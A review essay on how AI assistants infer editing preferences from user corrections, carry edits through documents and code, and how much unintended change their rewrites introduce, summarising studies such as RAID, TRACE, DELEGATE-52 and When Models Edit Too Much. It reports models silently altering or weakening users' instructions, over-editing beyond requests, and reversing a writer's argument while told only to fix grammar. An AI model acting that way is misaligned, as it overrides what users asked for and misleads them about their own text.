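Liang and colleagues found that keeping a transcript of the original conversation was usually safer than keeping a note. On high-stakes tasks that involved a single action, notes led two Claude models to skip a necessary check 4 to 20 times as often as transcripts did. But on tasks with a batch of actions, transcripts were about as harmful as notes, so keeping the transcript doesn't guarantee that a model will apply a preference only where it belongs. They also found that a note's breadth didn't reliably predict how much harm it caused.

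For the board report, the assistant could store a record like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Rule | Use the active voice where the sentence names who acted, and cut wordy phrases |
| Exceptions | Quotations (a guess) |
| Document type | Report |
| Reader | The board |
| Date | 3 March |
| Edits | Both sentences, before and after |
| Later evidence | None yet |

The document type and reader describe where the edits happened, but the assistant can't yet know whether either matters. If it records both with the rule, a later edit to a staff report can show that the rule isn't only for the board. Similarly, DoubleAgents, by Long and colleagues, records an e-mail edit together with the recipient and the stage of the work. In contrast, *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* prompted the model to "closely follow and strongly emphasize" the inferred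 preferences, without limiting when they applied.

An assistant that keeps the user's edits can infer the preference again if its description turns out to be wrong. CIPHER's descriptions led to better drafts than raw edits did, so it makes sense to draft from the description and keep the edits to check it against.

The date helps when two pieces of evidence conflict. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on software for controlling robots, describes a system that responds to a rejected action by deleting earlier records that the same action was acceptable in the same circumstances. A writing assistant could likewise drop a preference when the user starts undoing it in the kind of document it came from. If the user undoes it only in a different kind of document, the assistant should keep the preference and add an exception.

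The assistant also needs to keep track of where each rule came from. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes an assistant that ranks the user's current request above all stored preferences, and stated preferences above inferred ones. If the user rejects a preference, the assistant can't automatically add it again. Without that safeguard, an assistant that kept the two edits could infer the rejected rule from them again.

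### When the rule is too narrow

An assistant that used each rule only in documents exactly like the one it came from would avoid most scope errors, but the user would have to repeat the same corrections in the staff memo, the next proposal and every other new kind of document. It is therefore reasonable to apply some rules more widely. *Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes bullet points and concise structures in work e-mails. An assistant could reasonably extend that preference to a structured outline for a project meeting summary, but not to being blunt in casual chat.

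Users often have to repeat a correction even when the assistant has stored the rule. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) collected cases in which coding agents had broken preferences that a user had already explained, then tested six models on 29 checks from new tasks. With the memory system Mem0, the models broke the preference in 57.5% of checks. They still broke it in 46% when the prompt contained exactly the rules that applied, so retrieval didn't cause most of the failures.

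TellOnce stores the behavior the user wants along with its scope, conditions and exceptions. It leaves a rule inactive if the scope is unclear, and where possible it checks the agent's work against the rule. With this format and checking, the models broke preferences in 30% of checks. The comparison both changed the format and added the checking, so it doesn't isolate the effect of recording scope. The cases also came from one user, who stated the corrections in words. The measure counts only broken preferences, so an assistant could score well while applying its rules far too widely.

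Applying a preference too widely can do more harm than applying it too narrowly. A user who sees another passive sentence in a staff memo knows how to fix it, though they may be annoyed to do it again. If the assistant wrongly puts a journal article's methods section into the active voice, the user may not notice until a reviewer complains. This favors starting with a narrow rule and widening it as evidence comes in. After the edits to the board report, the rule would cover only reports to the board. If the user then makes the same kind of edit in a staff memo, the assistant could extend the rule to other internal documents but still leave the journal article alone.

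If an assistant waits for more evidence before applying an edit more broadly, the user has to repeat the correction at least once. Qwen-Audio-Agent similarly saves an inferred preference only when several sessions support it. Waiting seems reasonable for tone or voice, where a wrong guess affects every sentence. For a harmless choice such as a date format, the assistant could start with a broad rule, because the user will spot a mistake at once.

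## How accurately can one edit be carried to the other places that need it?

An assistant that has inferred the right rule can still miss places or change the wrong ones. The fullest evaluation that starts from a single edit is of RAID, a system by Guo and colleagues that spreads an engineer's correction through a technical dictionary. The dictionary explains the names of the tests a computer chip goes through during manufacturing. Each name is a string of abbreviations, such as XREG or OVSP, and a language model has drafted each test's description by guessing what they stand for. If the model guesses one abbreviation wrong, the description of every test whose name includes that abbreviation will be wrong too.

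### From one correction to many

Suppose an engineer opens one description and changes "cross-reference register" to "cross routing register". RAID then does the following, with GPT-5-mini inferring the intent and planning the changes:

1. It compares the two versions and decides whether the engineer corrected a wrong meaning, made a vague description more precise, or only changed the wording.
2. It works out which abbreviation the edit was about, in this case XREG, and displays its interpretation of the edit.
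3. It proposes a new definition of XREG beside the old one. The engineer can change the definition before applying it.
4. It describes in ordinary words the search it plans to run, such as one for all tests connected to XREG. The engineer can change this too.
5. It displays its instruction for the rewriting, drafts new descriptions of the tests it found, and waits for the engineer to accept or reject them.

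The search and the rewriting stay grayed out until the engineer approves the new definition. Step 2 is necessary because engineers in a preliminary study preferred to correct the description of a whole test rather than look up and correct the faulty abbreviation.

To test on public data, Guo and colleagues replaced the chip tests with drug names from RxTerms, a list published by the US National Library of Medicine. A name like "amlodipine 5 MG / hydrochlorothiazide 12.5 MG Oral Tablet" combines ingredients much as a chip test's name combines abbreviations. GPT-5-mini wrote descriptions of the ingredients, and Gemini 2.5 Flash altered 240 of them. It gave 80 ingredients the description of a related drug, made 80 descriptions too vague (such as "a blood pressure medication"), and changed only the wording of the other 80. Restoring the original description counted as the expert's edit.

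RAID misread one edit out of 240. It mistook a correction of meaning for a change of wording, so it didn't propagate it. The remaining 159 edits that needed propagation affected 2,744 drug entries, and RAID's search found all of them. For 153 of these edits it found nothing else. The other six edits produced 139 false matches:

| Edited ingredient | Drugs matched by mistake | False matches |
| --- | --- | --- |
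| tretinoin | isotretinoin | 43 |
| tetrabenazine | deutetrabenazine, valbenazine | 30 |
| dextroamphetamine | lisdexamfetamine | 28 |
| rutin | ibrutinib, zanubrutinib, acalabrutinib | 28 |
| citalopram | escitalopram | 8 |
| ibrutinib | remibrutinib | 2 |

RAID does not rewrite every entry it finds. It left both remibrutinib entries alone and most of those it had matched to rutin, but it rewrote 42 of the 43 isotretinoin entries. In total, it rewrote 115 descriptions that were already correct.

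Guo and colleagues attribute all the false matches to names that contain other names, as "isotretinoin" contains "tretinoin". A search for "board" that finds "onboarding" has the same problem, and whole-word matching would prevent it. But "lisdexamfetamine" doesn't contain "dextroamphetamine", and "valbenazine" doesn't contain "tetrabenazine". The drugs in each pair are closely related, so the search may also have matched something in their descriptions, which whole-word matching might not fix.

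### What the averages hide

RAID's search had an average precision of 98.6%, with every edit counting equally. A third of the edits were changes of wording, which scored 100% because RAID correctly propagated nothing. The other two thirds averaged about 98%. RAID matched 2,883 entries in total, and 2,744 of those matches (about 95%) were correct.

The errors came in clumps, so none of these figures describes what an engineer would experience. Most edits went perfectly, but the six bad ones matched an average of 23 wrong entries each. At this rate, an engineer who checked the searches for 20 edits would have a 46% chance of finding no false matches, and might then stop checking.

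The perfect recall applies only to the search. RAID then had to decide which of the entries it found to rewrite, and it was right 93.9% of the time after edits that corrected meaning and 87.9% of the time after edits that made vague descriptions precise. The errors include the 115 unnecessary rewrites and may also include entries that needed a new description but didn't get one.

For changes of wording, only 49.7% of these decisions were right, although RAID had classified all 80 edits as changes that shouldn't spread. This is because RAID still draws up a full plan for these edits, in case the expert wants to propagate them anyway. The search score apparently credits RAID for advising against propagation, while the rewriting score measures the results of running the plan. An engineer who followed RAID's advice wouldn't see these rewrites.

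RAID misread only one intent in 240, which is probably better than it would do in ordinary editing. Each simulated edit had one purpose and directly changed an ingredient's description, so RAID had less to work out than when an engineer corrects a whole test description. By contrast, each of the user's edits to the board report changed several things at once.

### What the engineers wanted

Four engineers also tried RAID on their company's own dictionary, making at least two corrections each. They rated its understanding of their intent at 4 out of 5, but sometimes wanted it to extend a correction further than it could. After redefining GLS1, for instance, they expected it to consider GLS2 and GLS3 as well. They also pointed to entries related by paired use or shared physical context, but the dictionary doesn't record those relationships.

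RAID's perfect recall in the drug test doesn't show that it can find the kind of place the engineers had in mind, because the test counted an entry as needing a change only if the list linked it to the edited ingredient.

The engineers also worried about how far a change would reach. RAID showed them how many entries a change would affect, but they wanted a better sense of which ones before applying it. When they disagreed with a new description, they wanted to correct it themselves, but the interface only let them adjust the search. Yet they also found it slow to review the proposals one by one, even when the proposals were right.

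### Predicting a programmer's next edit

RAID's dictionary lists the entries that use each abbreviation. Tools for programmers often lack such a list, so they use the programmer's last few edits to predict where the next one will be and what it will change. Blue-Pencil and Overwatch did this with explicit patterns, while newer tools mostly use neural networks.

*NES* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that more than 20,000 developers use at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. One model predicts where to edit next and another writes the change. For example, if a programmer adds a screen-reader label to the shared definition of a website's buttons, NES suggests the matching change in the code for one kind of button, then moves to the next kind. The programmer presses Tab to accept each step.

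Chen and colleagues trained NES to recognize when it should suggest nothing. They had a language model check whether each edit in their training data followed from the edits before it. If it didn't, they changed the correct answer to "no suggestion". They then tested the tool on 4,000 examples, half of which called for a move to a new place:

| | Right place when a move was due | No move when none was due |
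| --- | --- | --- |
| NES | 75.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude 4 | 67.0% | 9.6% |

Claude 4 found the next place to edit nearly as often as NES, but it almost always suggested a place even when no further edit was needed. The paper doesn't report precision, but its figures imply between 64% and 80% for NES and between 35% and 43% for Claude 4. Where each model falls in its range depends on how often it suggested a wrong place, rather than none, when it failed to find the right one.

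When given the location of the edit, NES wrote exactly the same change as the programmer in 27.7% of cases. Many of its other changes may have been acceptable, since there are often several ways to write the same edit.

The reported acceptance rates, 43% for changes and 52% for places, overstate how often developers accepted suggestions. Chen and colleagues multiplied the measured rates by 1.84, the average number of lines a developer accepted at a time, to make them comparable with tools that suggest more at once. Dividing by 1.84 gives actual rates of about 24% for changes and 28% for places.

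*Next Edit Prediction* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) used a test on 210 commits, which are sets of changes that programmers save together. The model sees the earlier edits in a commit and has to make the next one. The test separates finding the place for that edit from writing it.

| Model | Right place | Right change, possibly with others | Right change and nothing else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
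| Claude 4 Sonnet | 80.0% | 68.6% | 46.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.2% | 62.4% | 46.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 63.8% | 43.3% | 17.1% |

Haiku's scores of 63.8% and 17.1% only partly support Lu and colleagues' argument that a model can be good at finding places to edit but bad at writing the changes. In another 26% of cases, Haiku made the right change along with others, and the programmer may have made some of those extra changes later.

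The models in this test are old now, but the test was fairly easy. Lu and colleagues picked commits by hand, left out any that deleted or replaced code, and required all the edits to lie within about 80 lines of each other. Models can do very well when earlier edits establish a clear pattern. On another test, which asks for the remaining edit after a series of related ones, *Diff Diffusion* (2026) reports 83% accuracy for a conventional model and 81% for a version nearly three times as fast.

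### Searching a whole project

Related edits can also be in different files. *CoEdPilot* first picks out the files that probably need changes, then labels each line in them to show whether to keep it, replace it or insert something there. Some of the same researchers present a successor called TRACE in *Learning Project-wise Subsequent Code Edits* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and test both tools on projects that neither was trained on.

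| Test | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CoEdPilot finding files, 2024 | 79.5% | 72.9% |
| CoEdPilot finding lines, 2024 | 87.0% | 84.8% |
| CoEdPilot finding lines, new test | 48.4% | 61.8% |
| TRACE finding lines, new test | 69.6% | 67.9% |

The scores for lines are averages of the results for each label, including "keep". Most lines don't need changing, so "keep" is an easy label to get right and probably raises the averages.

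CoEdPilot missed some places because one edit can imply another without the reverse being true. If a programmer adds a call to a function from a library, the file also has to import that library. But if the programmer adds the import first, the tool can't tell where the call will go. It also had trouble with edits to comments and documentation, which are the parts of a program most like prose.

TRACE's main improvement is to use standard programming tools that can already list some of the places an edit affects. If a programmer adds an input to a function, for example, every line that calls the function has to supply it, and these tools can list those lines. TRACE uses a small model to predict when such a list would help, with 92% precision and 95% recall. When no list would help, TRACE scans the project with a neural network. Liu and colleagues found that 54% of 38,000 commits contained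 at least one group of edits that the standard tools could have located.

Deciding when to use the index takes some judgment. In one example, a programmer replaces `cap` with `maxChunkSize` on a single line, only because they want a different value there. The edit looks like the start of a rename, and a rename tool would have changed other lines and possibly other files.

Liu and colleagues then simulated programmers working through 500 real commits. Each simulation started with one edit already made, and the tool had to suggest the next edit, which could be anywhere in the project. TRACE's first suggestion was in the right place 35.2% of the time. It was in the right place and exactly matched the programmer's code 25.7% of the time, compared with 8.3% for CoEdPilot and 24.2% for version 0.46 of Cursor, a popular code editor.

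TRACE's lead over Cursor is small, and that version of Cursor was already old when the paper appeared. A more interesting difference is that 38.5% of TRACE's matching suggestions were in a different file from the previous edit, compared with 8.8% of Cursor's.

Even these figures don't measure how well a tool carries one edit through a project unaided. The tools also had a written description of the commit, so they didn't have to infer the programmer's aim from edits alone. The simulation always applied the correct change before moving on, so a tool's mistakes couldn't affect its later suggestions.

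Liu and colleagues also gave 24 students three tasks, with eight students using each tool. The table gives the average time in minutes.

| Task | TRACE | CoEdPilot | Cursor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 edits in 5 files | 3.7 | 5.5 | 16.1 |
| 9 edits in 2 files | 9.7 | 13.3 | 16.6 |
| 5 edits in 1 file | 4.9 | 9.8 | 3.5 |

Cursor was fastest when all the edits were in one file, where it could rewrite everything at once. With several files, its users had to work out which ones to open, and one user searched the wrong file until time ran out.

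Nearly all the students trusted their tool too much. After a few correct suggestions, they checked later ones less carefully, and when the program failed its tests, they spent a long time looking for the bad suggestion. A board report has no tests, so a user who accepted a bad rewrite might never find out.

A simple search can still be enough when the text to change is the same everywhere. In the 2024 study of CoEdPilot, participants had to change `range(arr)` to `range(len(arr))` throughout a project. People using GitHub Copilot, which didn't locate the places for them, finished slightly sooner on average than people using CoEdPilot, though the difference wasn't significant. Some of the Copilot users had searched for the expression.

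### Errors that add to the work

Every place in a spreadsheet has an address, such as cell C4, but the assistant still has to guess what the user will do next. Agrawal and colleagues built their test from 52 sequences of actions (11,907 actions in total), each of which recreates a real spreadsheet from an empty sheet. No record of the original work existed, so people checked and corrected the order of the actions.

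After each action, the model may suggest what comes next. If the simulated user accepts, the suggestion changes the spreadsheet, and the user has to undo any errors. Suppose a model suggests two correct borders but also colors a cell it shouldn't. The user no longer has to add the borders but has to clear the color, so the suggestion saves one action overall.

GPT-5 saved 27% of the actions this way, or 33% with reasoning turned on. The simulated user accepted a suggestion only if it saved at least one action, and could judge this perfectly because the test already contained the finished spreadsheet. Real users can't, so they would probably save less.

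In a version of the test where GPT-5 could suggest several actions at once, the savings depended heavily on what the user accepted:

| What the simulated user accepted | Actions saved |
| --- | --- |
| Anything that saved at least one action | 22% |
| Anything at least 90% correct | 17% |
| Anything at least 60% correct | 13% |
| Everything | −19% |

The loss of 19% therefore comes from accepting every suggestion, at an average precision of only 9%. The loss would have been larger, but the test stopped a sequence once the user had done 20% more work than the original, and 51 of the 52 sequences reached that limit. Suggestions with a moderate number of errors still saved work overall. That may not carry over to prose, because a subtle change of meaning is harder to see than a wrong color.

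Some of what a user does is impossible to predict from what they have done so far. To estimate how much, Agrawal and colleagues had four stronger models make two predictions each after every action. At least one prediction was correct for 68% of the cell contents and formatting in the finished spreadsheets. This is only a rough upper limit, because some of the correct predictions were probably luck, given eight attempts at every step, and a better model might predict things that all four missed.

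The acceptance rate for GPT-5's predictions rose from about 12.5% in the first tenth of a sequence to about 24% by the end, presumably because the user's habits had become clearer. The user of the board report stopped after two edits, so the assistant has about as little evidence as GPT-5 had at the start of a spreadsheet.

### Prose has no list of places

For some edits to prose, the assistant can look up the other places that may also need changing. If the user renames a department, the assistant can search for the old name. It can also follow links between headings, figures and references. In LEDGER, Wang and colleagues map a document by combining these explicit links with connections in meaning that a language model finds. When users gave written instructions, LEDGER kept documents consistent in 76% of cases, compared with 56% for a baseline.

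A map like this helps when two passages are about the same thing. But "The pilot was, after two delays, approved by the regional office" has nothing to do with the survey or the board's review. It needs changing only because it is in the passive voice and names who acted. No index lists such sentences, so the assistant has to read all 58 remaining sentences and judge each one.

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose 21 of 58 sentences need changing, and the assistant judges each sentence correctly 95% of the time. On average, it will miss one of the 21 and wrongly change about two of the other 37, for a precision of about 91% and a recall of 95%. If its errors are independent, the chance that it judges all 58 correctly is 0.95⁵⁸, or about 5%. Even at 99% accuracy, the chance is only 56%.

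The closest test on prose uses changes of fact. Kruthof (2026), in *EditPropBench*, told language models to change one fact in an artificial scientific paper and checked whether they updated everything that depended on it. In one example, the size of a collection falls from 215 documents to 80. Across the whole test, 1,907 sentences depended on a changed fact in one of four ways:

| How the sentence expresses the fact | Example | Share |
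| --- | --- | --- |
| States the value | "215 paper-like documents" | 65% |
| Uses the standard label | "a medium-scale evaluation suite" | 12% |
| Uses a common paraphrase | "of intermediate scope" | 9% |
| Describes it freely | "neither tiny nor sprawling" | 14% |

Models updated almost all sentences that stated the value or used the standard label. On paraphrases and free descriptions, the best of five systems, which used Claude Opus, succeeded 70.5% of the time and the worst 14.8%. Having Claude Opus write a short plan first lowered its score to 55.5%. Another language model judged the sentences' correctness and mostly agreed with a human rater on a small sample.

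Including the easy cases in the average makes the problem look smaller. In a version of the test that did so, plain find-and-replace updated 75% of the dependent sentences and GPT-5 mini updated 90%. A user who saw the correct number everywhere might assume the model had finished and overlook a phrase that still needed changing, such as "neither tiny nor sprawling".

*What Else Needs Fixing?* (Kikuta, 2026) also found that models missed necessary changes more often than they made unnecessary ones. The models had to carry a stated change through structured plans and records of up to 100 items, such as a travel itinerary or an invoice. They got the whole result exactly right in 68% to 93% of cases. Each model did better when it could see the conversation in which the user and a model had created the plan, because some of the connections between items appeared only there.

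Running a model several times can recover some of the missed places, depending on how the assistant combines the results. When Kikuta kept only the changes that all five attempts agreed on, the share of perfect results fell by 13 to 21 percentage points, because a place stayed unchanged if any one attempt missed it. Having the model choose the best of four complete attempts raised the share by 3 to 13 points.

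In both tests the user stated the change, so they measure how well an assistant finds and rewrites the other places, but not how well it infers a rule. Ding and colleagues do test inference in Word documents, but their instructions always identify the object to change, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. No published study seems to give an assistant a few style edits to a prose document and then count how many of the other places it changes correctly.

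Such a study could use a document like the board report. Several people would each edit two sentences, then mark which of the other 58 they wanted changed. The researchers would compare the assistant's changes with these marks, once when it had to infer the rule from the edits and once when it had the rule in the user's own words. If the assistant did much better with the user's rule, its main problem would be inferring the rule. If it missed the sentence about the pilot both times, its main problem would be finding the places that need the edit.

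## How much else changes when a model rewrites the text?

An assistant can apply the right rule to the right sentence and still write something the user didn't mean. "The samples were contaminated" is one of six passives in the board report that don't name an actor. Here are two ways to make it active:

| Rewrite | If the user wants such sentences left alone | If the user wants every passive changed |
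| --- | --- | --- |
| "Contaminants got into the samples" | Overgeneralization | Correct |
| "The lab contaminated the samples" | Overgeneralization and meaning drift | Meaning drift |

The user's rule determines whether the assistant should have changed the sentence at all, which was also the issue with RAID's unnecessary rewrites of drug descriptions. But the second rewrite contains an accusation against the lab, regardless of the rule.

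Drift can also affect sentences that clearly need changing. "The pilot was, after two delays, approved by the regional office" should become "The regional office approved the pilot after two delays". If the assistant writes "The regional office approved the pilot", it drops the delays. If it writes "The regional office delayed the pilot twice before approving it", it blames the office for them. Both versions still follow the rule, because they are active and concise.

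Researchers have measured such errors by telling models in words what to change, which tests how well a model carries out a change but not whether it can infer one. An assistant that works from a user's edits would make these errors in addition to any mistakes it makes in inferring the rule.

### Essays revised by students and by models

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and language models revised the same 86 essays. University students wrote the essays in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, arguing for or against self-driving cars. Each student revised their draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with one of five instructions. The two strictest instructions were to make only necessary corrections and to fix the grammar without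 changing the content.

To compare the revisions, the researchers turned each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers like the ones CIPHER uses to find similar documents. They reduced each list to two numbers by keeping the two directions in which the drafts varied most. They then drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision.

The students' arrows were short and pointed in many directions, while the models' arrows were longer and mostly pointed the same way, into a region with no human essays. GPT-5 mini moved the essays furthest and Claude Haiku the least. The shifts were largest when the models were told to complete or expand the essay, but they were still large when the models were told to make minimal edits or correct the grammar.

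The models also changed the kinds of words in the essays:

| Change from the first draft | Students | Models, general revision | Models, minimal edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% | Up 57–90% | Up 40–87% |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% | Down 40–60% | Down 31–56% |

Asking the models for minimal edits made surprisingly little difference, perhaps partly because they received the expert's comments with every instruction. A comment asking for better evidence conflicts with an instruction to fix only the grammar, so a model that followed the comment would seem to over-edit. But this can't be the main explanation, because the students had the same comments and changed much less. The researchers also found that the comments reduced the models' shifts.

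### What distance between embeddings misses

The long arrows could come from changes in style alone, because an embedding reflects topic, tone and vocabulary as well as claims. If a model replaced every personal anecdote with formal prose, the arrows would be long and parallel even if no essay's conclusion changed. Reducing the embeddings to two numbers may exaggerate the effect, since a style change shared by all the model revisions is likely to be one of the main ways the drafts differ.

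Embeddings can also miss a change of meaning. "The pilot met its target" and "The pilot missed its target" share a topic and all but one word, so an embedding model will usually place them close together.

Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, tested how well embeddings detect damage to a document. They had written a separate scoring program for each of 52 kinds of document. The recipe program, for example, extracts the ingredients, steps and tips. It lowers the score if 200 g of butter becomes 800 g, but not if it becomes 0.2 kg.

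Embeddings rated many damaged documents too highly compared with these programs. In the harder cases, where the damaged document was about as long as the original, one embedding model's rank correlation with the programs' scores was only about 0.40, roughly the same as for plain edit distance. GPT-5.4 did slightly better, at 0.47, when the researchers asked it to rate whether two documents meant the same.

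The best evidence of drift in the essays comes from reading them. One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that America may not be ready for self-driving cars. Claude Haiku, told to fix the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". This reverses the student's argument and contradicts the conclusion, which Haiku kept. Abdulhai and colleagues report that models frequently changed a writer's conclusion, usually in favor of self-driving cars. They base this on examples, so it isn't clear how often it happened.

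All three models were small, and newer ones have since replaced them. But newer models also change what people ask for. AlShikh (2026), in *I Know Better Than You*, gave 15 models 145 business tasks, such as writing up payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. He counted how often a model weakened or altered the instructions without mentioning it:

| Model | Instructions silently altered |
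| --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| All 13 models other than the two Claude models | 5.8% |

The models were writing new documents, so these figures don't measure drift in editing. But Claude Fable 5.2 is one of the strongest models available, so users can't assume that a more capable model will follow their requests more closely.

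### Twenty edits in a row

To check a long series of edits, researchers would normally have to prepare a correct version of the document for every step. Laban and colleagues avoid this in their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, by using edits that have an exact inverse:

1. The model receives a document and an instruction, such as to split an organization's accounts into separate files by type of expense.
2. In a new session, the model receives those files and the inverse instruction, which is to merge them into one file in date order.
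3. A scoring program compares the result with the original. A perfect model would score 100%.
4. The model continues from its own result with another pair of instructions, until it has done ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

The benchmark has 310 sets of documents from 52 domains, including recipes, music notation and crystallography. The documents to edit contain about 3,000 to 5,000 tokens. The model also sees 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that it doesn't need.

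| Model | Score after 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

The three best models lost about 25% of the content on average, and the average across all 19 models was about 50%. Python was the main exception, with 17 of the 19 models scoring at least 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, reached that level in only 11 of the 52 domains. Models generally did better with code and repetitive structures than with ordinary language.

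Weaker models mostly deleted things. The strongest models usually kept the right number of items but got some of them wrong, which is probably harder for a user to notice.

The 25% loss over 20 interactions works out to an average of about 1.4% per edit, but the losses were very uneven. About 80% of the damage came from round trips in which a document lost at least ten points at once. Half of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had no such drop.

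The score also covers an edit and its inverse together, so it can't show which of the two went wrong. A model can score well after a poor edit if the result is easy to reverse. Models carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, which may have inflated their scores. The score therefore measures how much content survives, not how many edits are correct.

The 25% figure isn't a forecast for the board report either. The benchmark leaves out edits such as "improve the writing style" because they have many acceptable results and no exact inverse. Many of its tasks also require reorganizing a whole document, and models did worse at that than at local changes.

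The report is also roughly 1,000 tokens long, which is shorter than most of the test documents. With documents of that size, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% after one round trip and 91.4% after ten. With documents of 10,000 tokens, it scored 90.1% and 59.9%. Repeated edits do more damage to longer documents. If the user keeps changing their mind about the style, the assistant should probably start each rewrite from the user's own text, so that it doesn't build on its earlier errors.

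### Why tools didn't help

In the main test, the models had to write out every changed file in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools to read files, write files and run code. With the tools, scores after 20 interactions were an average of six points lower, even though the tools could in principle have let the models change only what needed changing. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% without the tools to 68.3% with them.

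One reason is that using tools, about 8 to 12 calls per task, gave the models two to five times as much text to read, and models tend to do worse with long inputs. The tasks also required judgment about the text, so a short program usually couldn't do the whole job, and the models often went back to writing out files themselves. GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits and GPT-5.4 for 45%. The experiment therefore shows that having tools isn't enough, but not how well a model would do if it had to make small, separate changes.

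Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (May 2026) calls DELEGATE-52 a stress test and describes the tool setup as simplified. It points out that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work, but gives no figures for how much this helps.

GPT-4o scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. No scores seem to have appeared for later models, but at that rate of improvement, the best models of late 2026 probably lose less than 25%.

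### Bugs with a known minimal repair

Over-editing is easier to measure in code, because researchers can break a working program and know exactly what would fix it. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) put one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to repair the functions. About half needed only a single token changed, and none needed changes to more than two lines.

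In one case, a one-line change would have been enough, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60. Its version passed all five tests, so test results alone would not have shown the excessive editing.

The researchers measure over-editing by excess edit distance. Let *d* be the edit distance between two versions, counted in tokens and divided by the length of the longer one. Then

excess = *d*(broken code, model's repair) − *d*(broken code, minimal repair)

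The same formula works for the report if we count words. For the nine-word sentence about the launch, cutting only "in order" gives a distance of 2/9. The over-edited version, which also substitutes "group", "gathered" and "rollout", gives 5/9, so its excess is 3/9, or about 0.33.

The models received either a plain request to fix the function or the same request plus "but keep as much of the original code as possible". The table gives averages over 50 combinations of models and settings.

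| | Plain request | With the added words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excess edit distance | 0.195 | 0.131 |
| Repairs that passed the tests | | 2.3 points more |

The added words also reduced unnecessary complexity, such as extra branches and nesting, by 26.6%. Excess edit distance fell in all 50 combinations, and the pass rate rose in 40 of them. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting improved the most, from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 barely changed because it already edited little. Neither more reasoning nor a larger model reliably reduced over-editing.

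Zhu and colleagues checked their measure, excess edit distance, against human judgment. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model had written them. When most of them preferred the same repair, the measure matched their choice 94.8% of the time for ease of review and 96.9% of the time for faithfulness to the original.

A large excess isn't always a fault, though. In a separate check of 100 repairs with a high excess, about 82% of those that could be judged contained unnecessary edits, and the rest were legitimate alternative fixes.

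GPT-5.5 labeled 530 of the large repairs, and 34.7% of those changed the function's outputs or its effects on other data, even though they passed the tests. This is close to meaning drift in prose. More often, the models added unrequested checks or solved the whole problem again in a different way.

### Training a model to change less

Zhu and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to make smaller repairs. They tested it on kinds of bugs it hadn't been trained on, and on a general coding test where it had scored 32.6% before the training.

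| Training method | Bugs fixed | Excess edit distance | General coding score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imitating minimal repairs | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Preferring the smallest of several working repairs to the largest | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

The model that imitated minimal repairs fixed 93.2% of familiar bugs, but much of that skill didn't carry over to new ones. Its excess of −0.008 excludes the many repairs that failed, which is the only reason it looks impressive.

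During reinforcement learning, the model tried several repairs, and each one that passed the tests received a reward of 0.1 minus its excess edit distance. A repair that failed received −0.2, so a working repair with an excess above 0.3 scored lower than a broken one. When the researchers rewarded only correctness, the excess was 0.189, compared with 0.050 under the full reward.

The model also made smaller edits on real bugs in Java, a language that wasn't in the training. It changed 35.3 tokens on average, down from 51.9, while the share of bugs it fixed stayed about the same, at 7.0% compared with 7.4%. It fixed too few bugs for these results to show that it is a useful repair tool.

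A writing assistant couldn't be trained in exactly this way, because no test can confirm that a rewritten sentence keeps its meaning. If the reward favored small edits without checking the meaning, changing "before" to "after" would earn a high reward.

### Ways to limit the damage

An instruction to preserve the original is easy to add and worth including. But it removed only about a third of the excess edit distance in code, and the models revising essays still changed a great deal when told to make minimal edits. A more specific instruction, such as "change the voice and cut wordy phrases, but keep every name, number and qualification", might work better for the report, though none of these studies tested one.

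The assistant can protect the rest of the document more reliably by proposing separate replacements. The model writes only the sentences it changes, each paired with its original, and an ordinary program puts them into the document. The other sentences stay exactly the same because the model never rewrites them. The model can still read the whole report for context, as the baseline for LEDGER did in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

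A replacement can go wrong if its original text appears more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested search-and-replace on 97 edits, mostly to code, using correct edits so that only the format could cause errors. Eleven edits failed, all because the text to replace matched several places. Search-and-replace used 4,640 tokens in total, compared with 26,729 for writing out every document in full. "Prior to" probably appears several times in the report, so the assistant should match whole sentences or number them.

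The replacements should also be small. Tao and colleagues found that models produced less working code when they had to rewrite a wider stretch of it, including parts that were already correct. The same may be true of prose, in which case an assistant that needs to fix one sentence shouldn't rewrite the paragraph around it.

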